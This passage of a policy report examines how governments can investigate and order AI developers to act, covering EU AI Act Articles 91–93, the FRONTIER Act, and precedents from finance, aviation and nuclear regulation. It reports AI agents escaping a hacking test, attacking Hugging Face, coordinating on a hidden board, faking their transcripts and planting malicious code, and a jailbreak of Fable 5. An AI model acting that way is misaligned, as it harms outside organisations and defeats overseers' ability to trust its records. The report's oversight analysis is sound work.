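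Section 166 lets the regulator bring in an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person". The regulator can tell the firm to hire an expert it approves of, or appoint one itself, and the firm pays either way. The same power would suit AI regulation, because most governments employ few people who can understand a developer's internal records. A drafter can make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient expert by having the regulator choose the expert and write the questions.

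The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The operator must give these resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees. The operator's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to. Resident inspectors see how a plant runs on an ordinary day, which an investigator who arrives after an accident can't. But they can still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid, which had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked at the site, had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. An inspector at an AI developer would need an account on its internal systems more than office space.

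The strongest power is entry and seizure. Under section 176 of the British Act, a magistrate can issue a warrant to search premises and take documents, for example where a firm would probably destroy them if the regulator asked for them. This works less well for an AI developer, which may keep its records on rented servers in several countries. Seizing the model weights would also create another copy for someone to steal. In the first hours after an incident, an order not to delete anything would probably achieve more than a search.

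### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some of these powers over developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 91* page, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out how a request for information works:

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may start with a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It can skip this step.
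2. The Commission may request the documents that the Act obliges the developer to draw up, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request, if the panel needs the information for its own work.
3. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a wrong answer.
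4. The developer must reply. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may do so if the answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge whether the developer was complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. Systemic risks are roughly those large enough to affect the EU as a whole, and the Office can investigate them without sending written questions first. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can request access to the model, including its source code.

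A developer that gives a wrong answer or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a developer that searched its records carefully and still gave a wrong answer should not be fined.

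The Commission defined what access means in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and possibly more. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them, but it would also make a leak or a mistake by the evaluators harder to trace.

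*Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, objected to the draft regulation and called for stronger rights of defence and better protection of model security. The security concern is reasonable, since outside experts with access to model weights are an obvious target for thieves. The final regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to the choice of expert.

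Neither article lets the Commission search an office or compel an employee to attend an interview, although it can search business premises under EU competition law. If the Commission doubts a written answer, it can test the model but cannot make the engineer who ran it answer questions in person.

### The first binding requests

Until August 2026, the European Commission depended on developers to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

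The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August, and it used them within the month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Borak had already reported them. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

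The Commission did not name the recipients of the security requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers did not get one because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), by September the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what developers told it.

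In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), relaying the Euronews report, added that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The investigation seems to have consisted of asking questions, since ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Virkkunen was still describing a formal investigation as a possible later step in November.

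By then all the companies had answered the first requests, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a more specific set. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists the questions: how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A fine for wrong answers does little to solve this problem, because a company can honestly leave out an incident it has not noticed.

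It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that its research exemption covers testing. Article 2(8) exempts the research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that the exemption stopped applying once the agents escaped, an argument that could also be made about the AI Kill Switch Act's exception for testing. A developer could reply that "testing in real world conditions" means deliberate trials outside the laboratory, not escapes. The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, than for the unreleased model that also took part in the Hugging Face breach.

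Finland and Estonia have asked for an EU response plan for serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary has proposed a team of independent evaluators with security clearance.

### METR at OpenAI: access by consent

The most detailed outside inquiry into an AI incident so far used no legal powers. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

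OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a hidden message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. They excluded the full extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the study to 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July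 or later. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, so METR did not examine the later part.

METR also depended on OpenAI to select the evidence. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, after METR pointed out the gaps. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, it estimated that it had transcripts for a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An investigator with legal powers should run a similar check, because a company can leave out important records without meaning to.

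Even a complete set of transcripts would not have been fully reliable. The agents had experimented with faking their own records, and METR found faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. In one, an agent appears to run a command to print "REAL" and get back "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that the copies often accepted the point of view of the agent they were analysing. One described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. METR could not rule out that the copies had lied.

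About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. METR could not question this model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, closing it even to its own researchers. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing whether the behaviour would happen again. A law could require developers to keep such a model locked but available to an investigator under controlled conditions.

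The table lists the main kinds of evidence an investigator needs from an AI developer.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can be lost, altered or misread |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Which accounts, files and computers an agent used | The developer deletes old logs routinely; an agent with administrator rights edits them |
| Transcripts | What an agent did and the reasoning it wrote out | Resets leave gaps; agents fake entries; a reviewer trusts the agent's own account |
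| Access to the weights | Whether the behaviour recurs in new tests | The developer deletes the model or supplies a different version; the tests lack the original tools |
| Records of internal deployments | Which unreleased models staff use, and for what | The company's own list is incomplete; outsiders don't know what to ask for |
| Staff | Who knew what, and why they made a decision | People leave, forget or fear for their jobs |

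OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, but any investigator who needs to be invited back will feel the same pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, avoids much of this pressure because it decides what to examine and writes the findings itself, though airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff to its inquiries.

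### The American inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to produce documents, written answers and testimony. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is well placed to investigate whether a developer's public claims about safety were true, but it has a weaker basis for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to run.

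In the same month, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. Neither he nor the FTC appears to have published findings by early December. Republicans will lose control of the Senate in January, which will make it harder for Hawley to force OpenAI to answer. Senator Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

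Hassan had already requested an inquiry that needed no cooperation from developers. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In under 12 hours of testing, they obtained information from each chatbot that could help someone plan an attack. Covert testing gives a company no chance to prepare, but it covers only products the public can use. The investigators also could not see inside the companies. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the investigators could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

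### Evaluators, supervisors and the power to block

Each of these inquiries either began after something had gone wrong or looked only at products already on sale. A state could instead examine developers continuously, and the main disagreement is about whether its examiners should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend safety measures but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

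OpenAI's plan would give an underfunded evaluator very little influence. It also has no provision for delays caused by the developer, so a drafter who adopted it should start the time limit only when CAISI has full access. The plan would also have been poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach, which happened the month after OpenAI published it. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so it would not have needed a CAISI evaluation, and the duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models". The plan's periodic assessments by outside organisations might have covered the model, since they would include powerful models that a developer uses internally.

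In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes banning certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at all levels, as bank supervisors do. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. Wills accepts that they might grow too close to the industry, use their discretion arbitrarily or become a target for hackers. Having these powers also doesn't guarantee that supervisors will act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had similar powers but didn't use them forcefully enough.

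Embedded evaluators work inside the company but are employed by an outside organisation. They have some of the access a supervisor would have, but no authority over the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who stay for months could notice a pattern that METR had little chance of seeing in six days. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company can narrow their access or ask them to leave, and it is most likely to want to when they have found something embarrassing.

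Developers may be more open with an evaluator who can't block a release, which is the best argument for withholding that power. That advantage shrinks if the evaluator must report serious findings to an official who can block it, but without such a duty a developer could ignore a warning about a catastrophic risk. A drafter should probably accept some loss of openness and give resident evaluators a legal right of access, so that they can find things the company did not volunteer. The evaluators could leave minor problems for the developer to fix, but would have to report an imminent danger to the official who can give orders.

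## Ordering a developer to act or stop

When an official hears of an imminent danger at an AI developer, the best-known option is to order a model off the market, but this does nothing about a model that only the developer's own staff use. Other orders are faster, disrupt customers less or are easier to reverse, and an official will often need to give more than one at once.

### What an order can require

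The table compares six possible orders. The times are rough estimates for a cooperative developer that has planned for such an order. A developer that has never rehearsed a shutdown would take longer.

| Order | Speed | How to check compliance | Cost to customers | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep evidence | Minutes to hours | Compare the company's records with backups and its cloud provider's logs | Almost none, though the company keeps data it promised to delete | Yes |
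| Secure the weights | Hours to cut staff access; months for new hardware | Read access logs; have testers attempt a theft | Little | Yes, but it can't undo an earlier theft |
| Withdraw a model | Minutes to hours if the developer hosts it | Try to use it | High for anyone who has built a product on it | Yes if hosted; published weights stay in circulation |
| Limit internal use | Hours | Compare usage logs with total chip use | None at first; slower fixes and new products later | Yes |
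| Pause a training run | Minutes to an hour | Inspect saved copies of the model and chip use | None at first; the next model comes later | Yes, apart from lost time |
| Cut tool or internet access | Minutes to hours | Inspect network traffic; attempt a connection from inside | Chat still works; agents that search or run code stop | Yes |

The order to keep evidence should usually come first, because carrying out the other orders can destroy evidence. Switching off a server erases its working memory, and rebuilding it erases the traces of how an agent got in. The order should cover the exact version of the model that misbehaved, as well as logs and transcripts. It should also specify which accounts and dates it applies to, or the company may have to keep every customer's conversations indefinitely.

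An order to withdraw a model works well when customers reach it through the developer's own computers, because the developer can stop answering requests. A company that has built its customer service on the model then needs a replacement the same day. It may be able to use an older model, but software written around one model often works less well with another.

No order can recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied. Officials can forbid further downloads, which slows the spread, but anyone who already has the weights and enough chips can run the model, strip out its safeguards and pass it on. An order is far more useful before an open release than after. Afterwards, the government would probably do more good by warning likely victims and helping them fix the weaknesses the model can exploit.

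Limits on internal use matter because a dangerous model may never go on sale, as with the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They are also the hardest to check. An inspector could compare the chip time used by the jobs in the company's usage logs with the total time its chips ran. If the logged jobs cover only 80% of that time, somebody has to account for the other 20%.

Developers can pause a training run fairly easily because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume. Leaving 100,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each would waste $4.8 million a day, but the company could usually use them for other work, so a data centre's electricity use is poor evidence of a pause. An inspector could instead record the last checkpoint's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does, and later confirm that training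 resumed from the same file.

Cutting off agents' access to tools or the internet is often the narrowest way to deal with agents that hack. The block has to be in network equipment that the agents can't reach. The agents in the Hugging Face breach had already got past the limits of their test environment, so a setting inside that environment would not have been enough.

### When to order the cloud provider instead

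Many developers rent their computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The provider can suspend an account, block its network traffic or copy its disks as evidence, all without the developer's help.

Ordering the data centre operator to act is the better route when the developer can't or won't. The developer may be abroad while its servers are within the government's reach, or its agents may have taken over the accounts its engineers would use to stop them. This is also the only practical route when someone else is running copied or published weights on rented machines, because the original developer doesn't control those machines. The legal power may also be clearer, since the Australian Act and the British Bill both cover data centres more clearly than companies that train models.

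However, a cloud provider usually can't see which model a customer is running. It can shut down a group of machines but may not be able to cut off one dangerous agent's internet access without also cutting off a hospital's chatbot. If a developer uses three providers, officials would have to serve three orders at the same moment so that nobody has time to move the model. An order to a provider achieves nothing if the developer owns its data centres, as some of the largest do. Some providers also invest in the developers they serve, so they may not be neutral.

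In most emergencies it would make sense to give the developer the narrow order and tell the provider to preserve its records. The provider could then cut off the machines if the developer misses its deadline. The order to the provider should also forbid it from deleting anything in a suspended account, because providers often clear such accounts after a while.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 gives the European Commission power to "request" measures from providers of general-purpose models. The word is misleading, because a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission can make three kinds of request, where necessary and appropriate:

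- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with technical documents, copyright, summaries of training data and representatives in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- restriction of the model's availability on the market, its withdrawal or its recall.

For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from the organisations using it or disabling it for them. The definitions do not mention models, but the same distinction seems to be intended for them too.

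The first item omits Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to protect those models against theft and report serious incidents. If a provider's security is poor, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55, but appears able to order a fix only after an evaluation or by restricting the model's sale. Article 93 is also weak against a model that the developer uses only internally, because there is nothing on the market to restrict or withdraw.

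Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider's model poses systemic risk, the provider can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This can be quicker than designing a measure from outside, since the provider knows its own systems. But the provider will naturally offer the mildest commitments it thinks the Commission will accept.

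Someone also has to check that the provider keeps its commitments. In 2009, Microsoft gave binding commitments under EU competition law to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. The Commission relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. Between May 2011 and July 2012, Microsoft failed to show the choice screen to about 15 million users, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. Competition law expressly allows a fine for breaking a commitment. Article 101 of the AI Act allows one for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a provider could argue that a commitment it volunteered was not requested. The Commission should close that gap in the wording of each decision.

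Defying a measure carries the same maximum fine as giving the Commission a false answer, which for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply, then weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps take months, so fines under Article 101 give a company a reason to obey but can't make it act the same day.

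### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out a power to stop a developer in much more detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The bill leaves routine corrections largely to licensed private assessors, called independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire one. If an assessor finds that its earlier conclusions no longer hold, it must recommend further fixes. The developer has seven days to describe what it will do, and the assessor has another seven days to judge whether those steps are enough. The developer must send both documents to the Commerce Department within 21 days of receiving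 the assessor's report. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Under section 8, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model. This power covers every developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It has no exemption for testing, so it avoids the dispute over testing that would arise under the AI Kill Switch Act if another model escaped from a test.

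The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days unless a final order replaces it sooner. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order then lapses seven days after the decision. For example, an order served on 1 March would normally lapse on 15 April, but if the developer asks for a hearing on 2 March, the Secretary must decide by 1 April and the order lapses by 8 April.

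To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary needs a final order, with written findings, before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but only after a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Every order must describe the source of the danger, any corrective action the developer could take to remove it, the restrictions, the timetable for compliance and the criteria for lifting the order. The Secretary can limit the restrictions to certain users, purposes or channels of access, or apply them only while a given safeguard is missing. Section 8 does not expressly require the narrowest restriction, but the Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, which has nearly the same effect.

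The order also applies to altered versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a developer could evade the order by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. At that maximum rate, a single violation lasting 60 days would cost $600 million, the same as the maximum fine under Article 101 for a company with $20 billion of turnover.

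The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is far off. A court might interpret "imminent" more strictly, but a drafter could avoid the question by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period.

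The Secretary can restrict only the development, deployment and internal use of a model, even though the definition of catastrophic risk also includes its storage. If a developer left a dangerous model on a poorly protected server and nobody was using it, the Secretary would have no clear power to order better security. Section 8 also does not provide for an order to keep evidence.

The Secretary decides, and must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. Judges could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The department must tell Congress about each order within three days,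 but it has to publish only the final ones, so customers might lose a service for weeks without an official explanation.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes section 8 as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not use export controls for that purpose, but it could still use them on other grounds, as it could claim to have done against Anthropic in June. Section 8 would probably also rule out a separate order to a cloud provider. But an order to the developer binds anyone who knows of it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer, so the Secretary could send the provider a copy. The bill should specify whether merely continuing to rent out computers counts as participation.

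After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced.

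Trahan released a summary of a redraft on 19 November but had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. The redraft would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that it would expand incident reporting and require audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Neither account mentions a change to emergency orders, so the July text is still the one to check for those.

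### The cap on Boeing's production

Regulators in other industries have often had to limit a company because closing it would have done too much harm. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing workers had removed the panel during production and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. On 24 January it let them return to service after inspections, but told Boeing that it would not approve any increase in MAX production until satisfied that the company had resolved its quality problems.

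The announcement gave no number, but in practice the limit became 38 aircraft a month, the rate Boeing had been working up to before the accident. The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories of Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of the 89 product checks in the FAA's audit. In late February the agency gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan, and at the end of May the two sides agreed on six measures to watch, including the hours workers spent redoing faulty work, shortages of parts and the number of unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the factory.

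Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for most of the following year, partly because of a seven-week strike, and reached the limit only in mid-2025. The FAA reviewed the production lines and allowed 42 a month in October 2025, 21 months after imposing the cap.

The cap let airlines keep receiving aircraft, and anyone could check it by counting them. But it only limited output to 38 aircraft a month, so their quality depended mainly on the inspections. The cap's own effect on quality is hard to judge, because for much of the time Boeing could not have built more anyway. An equivalent order to an AI developer might freeze the number of agents it runs internally, or forbid it to give them new tools, while existing products stay on sale. Such a cap would be less useful if one agent could do serious damage by itself.

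Boeing also spent four months under the cap before it had an agreed set of measures to work on. Even then, its public summary did not give the values it had to reach for the cap to be raised. That left the FAA free to respond to whatever it found, but outsiders could not tell whether the FAA had raised the cap because the factory had improved or because Boeing and its customers were impatient.

### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

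The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went much further at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 it received a tip that control room staff were sleeping on duty. Its investigators found that operators, including supervisors, had slept or been inattentive on some shifts for at least five months, and that plant managers knew or should have known. On 31 March the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the plant's one operating reactor and not to restart the other, which was already down for refuelling.

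The order took effect immediately. The company could not restart either reactor until the NRC approved a detailed plan for safe operation. The NRC did not accept the first plan, which dealt too little with failures at the company's head office. The company's president and its chief executive left in early 1988. The company retrained operators, brought in new managers and revised the plan, which the NRC approved that autumn. The Commission allowed the first reactor to restart in April 1989, just over two years after the order, and the second followed later that year. The company raised power in stages while NRC inspectors watched.

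A full shutdown was easier to justify at Peach Bottom than a smaller measure would have been. The danger came from the people in charge of the reactor at night, and the reactor could not run safely without them. The plant's customers could also get electricity elsewhere. But to restart the plant, the company had to work out for itself what plan would be acceptable, and the hazard it had to fix turned out to be much wider than sleeping operators.

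A two-year shutdown could put a developer out of business, because AI models go through several generations in that time. An official who knew this might hesitate to order a shutdown even when it was necessary. A staged restart would make the decision easier. The developer could first run the model in isolation, then with a few customers and limited tools, and return to normal operation only if inspectors found no repeat of the problem.

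### Writing the order

Suppose that the Secretary of Commerce had held the FRONTIER Act's powers in July 2026, had known at once whose agents were attacking Hugging Face and had found that the risk met the bill's test. A usable order to OpenAI might have contained these terms:

- **Hazard:** agents running on an internal prototype and on GPT-5.6 Sol have left a hacking test and attacked another company's servers.
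- **Measure:** OpenAI must stop all agents in that test and run no further hacking tests on computers with a route to the internet. Its public products may stay online.
- **Deadline:** OpenAI must stop the agents within two hours, and a named executive must confirm this in writing within 24. The order lapses after 45 days unless a final order replaces it.
- **Test for lifting:** OpenAI has accounted for every agent that got out, and outside testers using the same models have failed to escape from the rebuilt environment in an agreed number of attempts.

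If the order told OpenAI to make its testing safe without naming the hazard, the company could rewrite a policy and claim to have complied. An official could also keep raising new objections, and a court would have no stated danger to judge the restrictions against.

A broader measure, such as switching off every OpenAI model, would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test, and it would not have stopped any programs the agents had installed on outside computers. Officials will wait longer for certainty before signing an order that does more damage to bystanders.

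The order needs a deadline for the company to comply. If it only says "promptly", lawyers could spend the night debating what that means while the agents keep running. The order also needs an expiry date, or it might stay in force long after the danger has passed. An official who lifts an order takes the blame for the next accident, but usually takes none for leaving it in place.

The test for lifting an order is the hardest part to write, because officials may not yet understand what went wrong. They could start with a provisional test and replace it once they know more, if they publish the change and the reason for it. The developer should know what the testers will try to show but not see the exact attacks in advance, because it may then block only those.

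## The June 2026 order against Anthropic, and the limits a statute can set

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Neither side has published the order, and most of the public record comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the order as a mistake.

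### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cyber security. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards.

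Researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts this account of what the researchers did.

The next steps are less certain. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already close to the Mythos release because large banks planned to use the model. Unnamed sources told Axios that Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not mention this deadline in either of its two public statements, and Axios does not say whether the 90 minutes began with the formal letter or an earlier conversation.

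The letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers and left its other models running. Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department issued the directive, so Anthropic is not the only source for its existence and main term.

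On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web described this as the end of a licence requirement in exchange for security commitments (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

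Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and rapid notice of significant jailbreaks. Having just lost its best model over a jailbreak, it may become reluctant to give that notice.

The government's account is short. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The phrase is strange because the administration's executive order, four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any mandatory preclearance of models.

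### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

A rule about who may receive an item works fairly well for physical goods. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told the chip maker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and Nvidia could hold back those orders while supplying other customers. To comply in the same way, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every user. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows the user's citizenship.

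Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Export law also allows civil penalties for accidental breaches, so continuing to serve people who merely seemed American would have been risky.

Many requests come from other software, which makes the problem worse. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into their own tools through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. If an American hospital used Fable 5 in its records system, for example, Anthropic would see requests from the hospital's account but would not know whether a Canadian nurse or an American doctor had made them.

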